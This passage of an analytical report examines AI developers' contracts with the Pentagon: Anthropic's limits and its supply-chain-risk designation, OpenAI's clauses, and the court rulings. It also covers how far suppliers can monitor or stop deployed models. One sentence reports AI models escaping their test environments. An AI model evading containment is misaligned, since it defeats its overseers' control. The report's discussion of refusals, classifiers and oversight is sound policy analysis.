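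Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected to the arrangement itself. She told The Intercept that companies reporting on the risks of their own products have a conflict of interest, that their forecasts so far have come with little evidence, and that independent assessment would serve the public better. But developers know their models better than anyone else, and the Pentagon needs that knowledge to test them. Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's former AI center, told DefenseScoop that officials should simply have said they would work with the four companies to understand how they test and attack their own models. The Pentagon might sensibly use the companies' technical knowledge while leaving the judgment of risk to somebody else.

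Companies have also lent staff to the military. In June 2025 the US Army swore in four technology executives as part-time reserve officers to advise it, including Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Andrew Bosworth of Meta. OpenAI's classified agreement of February 2026 provides for company engineers with security clearances to work alongside the government, with safety researchers "in the loop" (OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026)). Before the deal, a source told Axios that the company wanted cleared researchers who could track how the military used its models and advise officials on risks (*Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026)). It is not yet publicly known whether such researchers will have much influence on military practice or will mostly fix software.

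### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 9, 2026 was the Pentagon's first since the four developers had contracted to advise on its strategies. Much of it would please a company that sells models. Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for future purchases (Department of War (2026)). He also told commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a system does what people intend. But Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) pointed out that the Biden administration's 2023 strategy had already emphasized rapid adoption of commercial frontier models, so the developers may have had little influence even on the parts that favor them.

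Hegseth's paragraph on safeguards, headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", contrasts "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". He barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." He gave the CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for model objectivity and directed it to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment had 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

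Hegseth did not repeal the earlier safeguards by name. Their position after the memorandum is as follows.

| Safeguard | Origin | Position after January 9, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles | Defense Innovation Board, 2019; Pentagon, 2020 | Missing from the memorandum, though a senior official said in February that they still applied |
| Generative AI guidance and toolkit | CDAO, 2023 and 2024 | Subject to the order to align existing guidance |
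| Human judgment over the use of force | Directive 3000.09, 2012 and 2023 | Not mentioned; the White House ordered an update in June |
| Framework of prohibited uses | White House, October 2024 | Lost its basis when the White House rescinded the parent memorandum in June |
| Developers' usage policies | Companies' own rules | To give way to "any lawful use" in contracts |

The senior official was Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. In Defense One's *The Pentagon says it's getting its AI providers on 'the same baseline'* (2026), he said that people in a hierarchical department follow the policies its secretary has approved, so adherence to the principles was "not an issue." Members of Congress were less confident. A letter that Senator Warner's office (2026) published in March raised the possibility of "deliberate flouting" of AI governance and cited the department's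 refusal to write limits on autonomous weapons and bulk surveillance into a contract.

Hegseth also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. On a plain reading, this covers the ethical principles and perhaps the weapon reviews under Directive 3000.09, since both are department policy. It is not clear whether the board has waived either. Most of what advisers helped write between 2019 and 2024 was never made law, so it is less secure than a statutory safeguard would be.

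A further order reduces suppliers' bargaining power by requiring program managers to build AI systems with modular interfaces, so that another company can replace a component without the original contractor's help. This lowers S, the cost of switching in the previous section's bargaining model. The Pentagon has good practical reasons to want replaceable parts, but the effect on the conditions suppliers can set would be the same whatever its motive.

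### Who changed whom

There is evidence that developers influenced the Pentagon in a few places. Technology executives helped write the 2020 principles, the department asks developers for advice on strategy under its contracts, and officials have used companies' expertise on testing. OpenAI also says that in 2026 it asked the department to offer OpenAI's contract terms to every developer. If officials had agreed, one company's conditions would have become general policy.

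There is more evidence that the Pentagon influenced AI developers, or at least that they moved toward its position, than that they influenced the Pentagon. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all relaxed their restrictions in 2024. OpenAI later agreed to lift some of its limits on ChatGPT for the Pentagon's unclassified GenAI.mil network, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Russian portal Mail.ru. The Pentagon also wanted changes to the models. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) quotes a contract document that describes versions of OpenAI's models with "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI says that the document was a draft and that the department removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. If OpenAI's account is right, the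 company used its position as a supplier to block a Pentagon request, which is a real but modest form of influence.

The companies may have moved toward the Pentagon's position because they changed their minds about national security, wanted government revenue or followed their competitors, so the shift does not prove that the Pentagon caused it. Anthropic's exceptions covered foreign intelligence but not weapons, which looks more like choosing which uses to allow than giving in to customers. Still, a developer that claims to have shaped the Pentagon should be able to name a safeguard in department-wide policy that exists because of its advice, and none seems to have done so for the period since 2023.

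Frontier developers' usage policies influenced Pentagon policy, in the sense used here, mainly by prompting the department to demand their removal, which the developers did not want. Hegseth's order against usage-policy constraints would have had no purpose without those policies. Michael gave the reason for the demand when he described an "extremely dangerous" hypothetical in which a military AI agent stops working because of safeguards its maker built in. He also said that the department had signed the 2025 contracts "without a lot of specificity". When Anthropic held to its limits, the Pentagon signed up more suppliers, and its announcement of the May 2026 agreements specifies "lawful operational use" (Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*).

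### The working group announced in March 2026

Unlike separate contracts, a standing forum might let developers influence policy for the whole department. On March 2, 2026, OpenAI announced that the Pentagon planned to convene a working group of leaders from frontier developers, cloud providers and the department's policy and operational staff. OpenAI said it would take part and expected the group to be an important forum for discussing new AI capabilities, privacy and national-security challenges.

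No public report seems to show that the group has met, named its members or produced a document. It may have met in private, as Pentagon advisory groups often do when the subject is classified. But the main later decision on suppliers' limits, the White House memorandum of June 2026, went against what a developer that sets such limits would have asked for.

By August some companies were instead pitching safety measures to the White House, largely in secret, after AI models had escaped their test environments, and lawmakers complained that the administration's approach was "ad-hoc" (Tucker (2026), *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). According to the article's summary, the companies were also trying to keep federal contracts flowing.

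## The limits AI suppliers wrote into Pentagon contracts

A developer can ask for limits in its own contract even if it has not changed the Pentagon's general policy. In early 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both did so, naming mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons as uses they would not support. The Pentagon signed with OpenAI and excluded Anthropic from its supply chain. Two court cases over that exclusion have made much more of the negotiations public than usual.

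### What Anthropic asked for

The Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's two limits for about two years. Intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, through Anthropic's partners. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the final ruling in one of the two cases, records that the usage policy for this work always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. By January 2026 the policy allowed some things the commercial policy did not, including offensive cyber operations. While these limits applied, the department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed the July 2025 agreement.

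In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Defense Department began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and to let it, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained its objections in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. Better models could remove the weapons objection but probably not the surveillance one, since Anthropic also called mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental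 rights, according to Harris and Cho.

Amodei told Michael that the proposals were based on Anthropic's knowledge of how the models fail, and that the company was not questioning the department's expertise in running operations. Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its deeply held values, so its objection was moral as well as technical. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

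### Why the Pentagon refused

The Pentagon mainly argued that the law, and the officials responsible for following it, should determine how the armed forces use a lawful tool. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no vendor would ever hold a veto over the department. Three days later he publicly accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military."

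Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made a calmer version of the argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he objected to suppliers of mission-critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders could not be sure what the system would do.

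Michael gave more specific reasons in a four-page memorandum dated March 2. He wrote that Anthropic had insisted on terms that went beyond the law, demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain", used the negotiations for publicity, and questioned the use of its technology during active operations.

The two sides disagree about the approval role. Michael said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. Anthropic could see such an exception as a concession because it would loosen the limit, but a commander in combat would have to call the company before acting. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, swore that the company never wanted a say in operational decisions. It had offered wording to rule this out, according to the LessWrong commentary *Anthropic vs DoW 6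 The Court Rules*.

The operation Michael mentioned was apparently the capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic entered press accounts identifying the operation into the record. An unnamed Anthropic executive had commented on Claude's role to a software vendor that supports operations. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about reliability, legality or something else. Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. Still, officials could reasonably worry about a supplier that raised such questions about a real operation.

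The surveillance limit seems to have ruled out little that the Pentagon planned to do. OpenAI says the department told the company that mass domestic surveillance is illegal and that the department had no plans to conduct it. If so, the department was mainly refusing to let a supplier set the rule.

### OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks on February 28, the day after Trump told agencies to stop using Claude. It published excerpts from the contract and listed three "red lines", including a ban on using its technology to direct autonomous weapons.

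The contract is narrower. It lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes." It bars the department from letting the system direct such weapons "independently", but only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control."

The last part limits the clause to cases where some other rule already requires human control. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear policy, for example, promised to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, so as long as that policy stands, the clause would bar OpenAI's model from making them alone. But if a commander launches a drone that picks its own targets and has passed the senior review under Directive 3000.09, the decision to launch may already count as the human judgment the directive requires. If no other rule requires human control after launch, the clause would not apply.

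The word "independently" narrows the clause further, since a model that ranks targets for an officer to approve is not directing a weapon independently. The contract also requires rigorous testing of AI used in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, a requirement that would be unnecessary if the contract banned such uses altogether.

Under the clause, if the Pentagon violated its own policy, it would also breach the contract, and OpenAI says it could then end the agreement. But the clause is weak evidence of influence, because it leaves the department as free to use autonomous weapons as it was before.

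### Surveillance and the March 2 amendment

OpenAI's first published text on surveillance required the department to follow the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and other existing authorities when handling private information. It also barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. This wording did not rule out constrained monitoring, or monitoring of data that the law may not treat as private, such as phone location records sold by brokers.

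On March 2 OpenAI and the department added two sentences. Under the first, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals." In the second, the department states its understanding that this prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring, including by buying or using commercially acquired personal data. OpenAI also says the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), will not use the services without a new agreement.

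The promise not to track Americans with purchased data is the strongest limit in the published text. US agencies can often buy records that they would need a court order to demand, so the promise goes beyond obeying the law. It also partly addresses Amodei's point that the law has not kept up with AI.

Because the new sentences use the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", they still do not cover information about Americans that analysts pick up while pursuing a foreign target. The first sentence also begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", so the department could read it as prohibiting only what those laws prohibit. The mention of purchased data counts against that reading, since it would add almost nothing if the clause merely repeated the law. The amendment left the weapons clause unchanged.

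### Whether the contract freezes today's policies

If the contract depends on Pentagon policy, the Pentagon might weaken the contract by changing the policy. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so use of its models must meet the current standards even if the government later relaxes them.

The published clauses support this only in part. They cite Directive 3000.09, dated January 25, 2023, but only in the sentence about testing. The clause on human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" with no date. The names of the surveillance statutes include years, but lawyers normally use those names for a statute as Congress has since amended it, so the years do not limit the contract to the original versions. The clause also requires compliance with "applicable" department directives, which would ordinarily mean those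 in force at the time.

A clause that OpenAI has not published may tie the contract to the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. If no clause does, the Pentagon could narrow the weapons limit by rewriting its own policy, for example in the pending update of the directive. Even the 2023 version allows autonomous weapons that pass review.

### Cloud deployment and the safety stack

OpenAI relies on more than the contract's wording. It runs its models only in the cloud and will not install them on edge devices, which are computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need to run models on such devices. It also keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, runs and updates classifiers to check that nobody crosses its red lines, and involves staff with security clearances.

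On paper, these arrangements give OpenAI more technical control than Anthropic had. The California court found that the limits on Claude Gov were purely contractual. A monitoring tool recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic could not see them and the tool could not block anything. OpenAI says that other developers had reduced their guardrails and relied on usage policies, which seems a fair description of Claude Gov.

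The cloud restriction would prevent an OpenAI model from running a drone that has lost its data link, but a model in the cloud could still choose targets and send them to a weapon over a working connection. OpenAI's classifiers might catch this, but the published parts of the contract do not specify what happens if a classifier blocks a request that the department considers lawful. The question is more pressing because the June White House memorandum directs agencies not to let companies block such systems. No public document seems to explain how OpenAI's control of its safety stack fits with that instruction.

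In an internal memorandum dated February 27, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on "safety theater" and described much of their messaging as lies. The Information published the memorandum, and the government later cited it in court. Amodei was a competitor who had just lost the Pentagon as a customer, and he wrote before the March 2 amendment, which addresses part of his criticism. OpenAI says its limits are easier to enforce than those in Anthropic's original contract. It also said that it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal, and that it had told the government not to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

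The Pentagon's acceptance of OpenAI's arrangement fits poorly with one of its arguments against Anthropic. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior mid-operation, but the California court found that Anthropic could not do so once a model was deployed. OpenAI says that it updates the classifiers around its models. Officials may have trusted OpenAI more because it had accepted "all lawful purposes", but in that case they were concerned more with a supplier's willingness to cooperate than with its technical access.

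### Google and xAI

Neither Google nor xAI seems to have published its 2026 agreement for classified work. Press accounts say that Google has no veto over how the Pentagon uses its models and will help adjust the filters around them. If so, Google has agreed to help change its safeguards, while OpenAI says it controls its own. On xAI, Harris and Cho say only that the Pentagon had agreed to use the company's models on classified systems by May 1.

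| Developer | Permitted use | Known limits | Available evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (proposed) | Most military uses | No fully autonomous weapons; no mass surveillance of Americans | Court rulings and sworn statements |
| OpenAI (signed) | All lawful purposes | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where another rule requires human control; no intentional domestic surveillance | Excerpts that OpenAI published |
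| Google (signed) | Lawful operational use | No veto; help with adjusting filters | Pentagon announcement and press accounts |
| xAI (signed) | Lawful operational use | None public | Pentagon announcement |

Anthropic had offered to disclaim any role in operational decisions, so a "no veto" clause like Google's was probably not the main obstacle. Anthropic wanted prohibitions that would apply whatever the law or Pentagon policy allowed. OpenAI accepted a general permission and added limits that mostly refer to rules the government writes and interprets.

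### From ultimatum to designation

At the February 24 meeting Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses." If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. He also raised the possibility of using the 1950 Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its limits. On February 26 Amodei said publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted.

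At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, a ban that would have covered work unrelated to defense. The State Department, the Treasury and other agencies began cutting off access within days.

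Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, under two statutes. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On March 5 the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because challenges under the two statutes involved go to different courts. One statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national-security systems, and Anthropic challenged its designation under that statute in a federal district court in California. Challenges under the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

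### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found that Anthropic did not meet this definition, that the department had skipped required steps, and that it had denied the company a fair chance to respond first. The department had retreated from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

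She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael's memorandum cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason it posed a greater risk. The government argued that it would have reached the same judgment if Anthropic had refused the contract term without criticizing it publicly. Lin rejected this, partly because the same limits had been in place for two years without any sign of alarm. She also pointed to Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

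Lin blocked the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. Her ruling could protect Anthropic from unlawful punishment, but it did not make the Pentagon agree to the limits the company wanted in its contract, because she accepted that the department was free to choose its AI vendor.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation during the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military procurement during a war. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block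 US Supply-Risk Label*.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, started from FASCSA's definition of a supply-chain risk, which is the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, insert unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation, so as to deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate its function.

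Anthropic argued that this language was aimed at hostile actors who work covertly, not at a company that openly states its restrictions. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, with or without a bad motive. It had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the statute covers a supplier's actions regardless of motive. Since Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, the majority considered manipulation certain.

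The majority pointed to past refusals. In 2025 Claude turned down some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin had given this little weight, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked with it on a fix. The majority also cited the dispute over the overseas operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the department feared people could die if the model stopped cooperating mid-operation, and that the court found this fear reasonable. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The court still thought it enough that the company trains the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

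Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented. She read FASCSA as a law against "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means." In her view, the majority's reading would necessarily make a contractor a risk whenever it could enforce a restriction the department thought unreasonable. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that backed Anthropic in court, makes much the same objection.

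The majority has a point that a refusal in combat does the same harm whatever the supplier intended. But its definition is so broad that it would seem to cover OpenAI's safety stack, which also exists to block some requests. Suppliers would then depend on the secretary's discretion.

The two rulings are consistent as readings of different statutes, because "adversary" in one suggests hostility and "any person" in the other does not. They disagree more directly about motive. Lin found that the government had retaliated against speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential. Michael cited both the contract terms and the press statements in his memorandum, so each court could find support in it. For now, the department may keep Anthropic's products out of its own systems and out of the work contractors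 do for it, but it cannot enforce Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with the company.

### The request for rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility. On November 18 the government replied that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, for Law360). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. No decision seems to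 have become public by early December.

Michael has not softened his position, telling CNBC on November 20 that Anthropic is "definitely" a supply-chain risk because its terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development (Freedom Bunker's *Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). In RedState's account of the case, however, Anthropic allowed weapons development and refused only the two uses it had named. Michael may have meant the company's ordinary terms.

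### Who had leverage

The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million over two years, an average of $100 million a year. That was about 0.7% of Anthropic's run-rate revenue (an annual estimate based on current sales) of $14 billion in February 2026, and about 0.2% of the more than $47 billion it had reached by May. Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, so threatening to cancel it gave the Pentagon little leverage.

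The threat to Anthropic's other business was much larger. The company told the California court that the full restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." More than a hundred business customers contacted it with doubts, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. The government could also affect Anthropic's sales in other ways. In June the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using two new models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone until the order was lifted 18 days later. Harris and Cho do not say that this order was connected to the contract dispute.

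Anthropic kept its limits and still went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion. But Lin had blocked the broadest part of the punishment within a month, so this outcome doesn't show that the punishment was too weak to matter. A company with less money or a weaker legal case might have given in.

The Pentagon also depended on Anthropic to some extent. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", the department gave itself six months to remove it, and US forces used it in the Iran war after the talks with Anthropic had failed. In April senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, Anthropic's new model for finding software vulnerabilities, and the press reported that the NSA had begun using it. But Anthropic's rivals were ready to sell on the department's terms, and it accepted the disruption of switching rather than the two limits.

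Anthropic therefore had enough leverage to refuse, but not to keep the limits it already had. Michael's email of March 4 suggests that a compromise was still possible then, though the court rulings do not give the text of the draft he thought was close. OpenAI got its surveillance amendment that same week, when the quarrel with Anthropic had made domestic surveillance a public issue. The published record does not show whether OpenAI would have got it otherwise.

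## What a supplier can see and stop after the sale

Even if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's two limits, Anthropic would have had trouble finding out whether anyone was breaking them, because its model ran inside another company's software on classified networks. How much any supplier can see or stop after delivery depends on who runs the model and where.

### How Claude reached Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to label objects in drone footage. Google left the project after its employees protested in 2018, and Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and identifies possible targets. Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million in 2024, and the Pentagon raised the ceiling to $1.3 billion a year later, according to The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, which relayed a Reuters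 report. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it stable long-term funding. He put the Army in charge of future contracts with Palantir.

Claude became available to US intelligence and defense agencies in November 2024 through a partnership with Palantir, according to the court text in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. Palantir built Claude into Maven that year. The Pentagon had a contract with Palantir, and Palantir had one with Anthropic. The companies running the platforms, rather than the commands using them, agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic's separate $200 million agreement with the Pentagon came later.

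If an officer had used Claude in Maven for something the policy forbade, Anthropic would have had to complain first to Palantir. Palantir held Maven-related contracts potentially worth more than $1 billion, so it had little commercial reason to report its customer.

### What Anthropic could see

Anthropic could see almost nothing of how the military used Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's role on Pentagon systems ended when it provided the model. It could not read users' prompts, access the risk scores, or change or disable a deployed model.

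A deployed Claude model does not change with use. Anthropic cannot patch it the way companies patch software, and has to train a new model to replace it. The Pentagon and the cloud providers test each new model, without Anthropic's supervision, before anyone uses it in operations.

Anthropic could still learn about misuse from its partners, customers' feedback or the press. But asking questions carried risks, as the Pentagon's reaction to one executive's comment about an operation showed. A supplier that cannot see its product in use has to ask how it is being used, and a ministry may take the question as interference.

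### Who decides on a strike

Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve targets. Anthropic had no part in that process. But Futurism's *Killer Claude* relays a Washington Post report in which sources said that Maven, with Claude built in, produced precise coordinates for strikes on Iran and ranked the targets by importance. An officer who approves a target from such a list makes the formal decision, but the software has already narrowed the choice.

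Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", as Military Times reported. The person approving may lack the time or information to challenge a recommendation. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace cautioned against blaming AI for every problem, because it can also help verify intelligence and because commanders decide how much civilian harm to accept.

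Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons would not have covered this use, because a person still approved each target. Even perfect enforcement of the limit would not have changed how Maven worked.

### Claude in the Iran war

The United States began striking Iran on February 28, the day after President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Two unnamed people familiar with the military's AI programs told CBS News that US forces used Claude during the strikes, according to Straight Arrow News' *Anthropic tries to repair Pentagon ties after AI used in Iran war*. In mid-March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, confirmed on the record that operations in Iran were using Anthropic products and said it would take more than a month to start moving off them (Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)).

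Neither account shows that Claude proposed any particular target. This use also did not violate the ban, because Hegseth had required Anthropic to keep providing its services during the phase-out.

Trump had threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful in that period. The company had already offered to keep its models available on its proposed terms "for as long as required" (Anthropic).

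### Why the removal ran late

The six months that began with Hegseth's announcement ended on August 27, and the 180 days in the later removal order ended on September 1. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

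Replacing Claude was slow because Maven used prompts and workflows built with it. A source told Reuters, in *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the system. Any replacement also had to pass security reviews, and an expert told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. The Marines did not wait for the replacement. In March a Marine Corps colonel told Janes that they would not use Claude in Maven.

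Accounts differ on whether Maven caused the final delay. El Colombiano, relaying the BBC, attributed it to Palantir's close integration of Claude into Maven. Michael said that the Maven work had moved "months ago", which would mean that other classified systems were causing the delay. He had an interest in making the transition look smooth, but he was also better placed to know. In November, when CNBC asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he ruled out "war activities", supply-chain work and the uses that Anthropic refuses (Freedom Bunker), which left open the possibility of some other use.

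### Whether being hard to replace helped Anthropic

In February an official conceded that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly because the other companies were "just behind" in specialized government applications (Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026)). According to the bargaining model set out earlier, that lead and the difficulty of switching should have let Anthropic insist on a fairly burdensome limit. The Pentagon kept negotiating until early March, so its dependence may have given Anthropic some time, but the company secured neither limit.

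One reason is that the Pentagon already had the model. Switching costs give a supplier leverage if the buyer loses the product when the supplier leaves. Anthropic could not switch off the installed copies, so the Pentagon could keep using Claude while it prepared a replacement. Anthropic might have gone to court to enforce its contract terms, but it offered to cooperate. Its remaining leverage was over future models, and rivals were catching up. By September, Michael claimed that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude. If he was right, Anthropic's lead had lasted about seven months.

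The Pentagon also came to see its dependence on one model as a problem in itself. Michael called it a mistake even without a dispute, because any developer might fall behind. This ordinary purchasing argument weakens every supplier's position.

In *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, Amodei called it contradictory to threaten Anthropic with both the designation and the Defense Production Act. The two threats are hard to reconcile if the government fears sabotage, but they are consistent if it fears dependence, because a supplier it does not trust and cannot replace is a risk.

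### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

A supplier that runs the service itself can stop it after the sale. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing a vast number of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft opened a review, and on September 25 its president, Brad Smith, told employees that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defense ministry.

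Smith said that Microsoft had not read the customer's content, in keeping with its privacy commitments. The reviewers used the company's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages. These supported parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft could see what it had supplied and how much, but it relied on journalists to learn what the data was. In May it had said it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

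Microsoft kept providing other services, including cybersecurity. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data elsewhere soon after the first article. The cutoff changed what Microsoft supplied, but there is much less reason to think it changed the surveillance.

### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX has had more direct control over Starlink, its satellite internet service, because it decides where the network works and which terminals may connect. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. In February 2023 Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, said that SpaceX had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones, a use she said the company had never intended.

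Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had also ordered Starlink coverage cut in part of southern Ukraine during the 2022 counteroffensive, and that troops lost communications. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If the report is right, the cutoff is the clearest case of what the Pentagon says it fears.

The same control can also help a military. In early 2026 SpaceX worked with Ukraine to block unregistered terminals, which disrupted Russian units using Starlink. Despite the earlier limits, the Pentagon contracted with SpaceX in 2023 to provide the service to Ukraine.

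### OpenAI's models under Microsoft's terms

OpenAI's policy did not cover some defense users of its models. Microsoft sells the models through its Azure service, and Wired reported in March 2026 that Pentagon staff had tried them there in 2023, when OpenAI still banned military use. Both companies told Wired that Microsoft's terms, not OpenAI's policy, applied to the Azure version.

In 2024 Microsoft also put a version of GPT-4 on a cloud with no internet connection for US intelligence agencies. OpenAI could hardly have monitored that copy from outside. The cloud restriction and the classifiers in OpenAI's February 2026 agreement at least address both gaps.

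### Which controls survive

The means of control differ in how well they survive an integrator, a classified network, and a copy on the buyer's own hardware.

| Means of control | Through an integrator | On a classified network | On the buyer's own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Only if the integrator passes the terms on | Valid, but breaches are hard to detect | Valid, but breaches are hard to detect |
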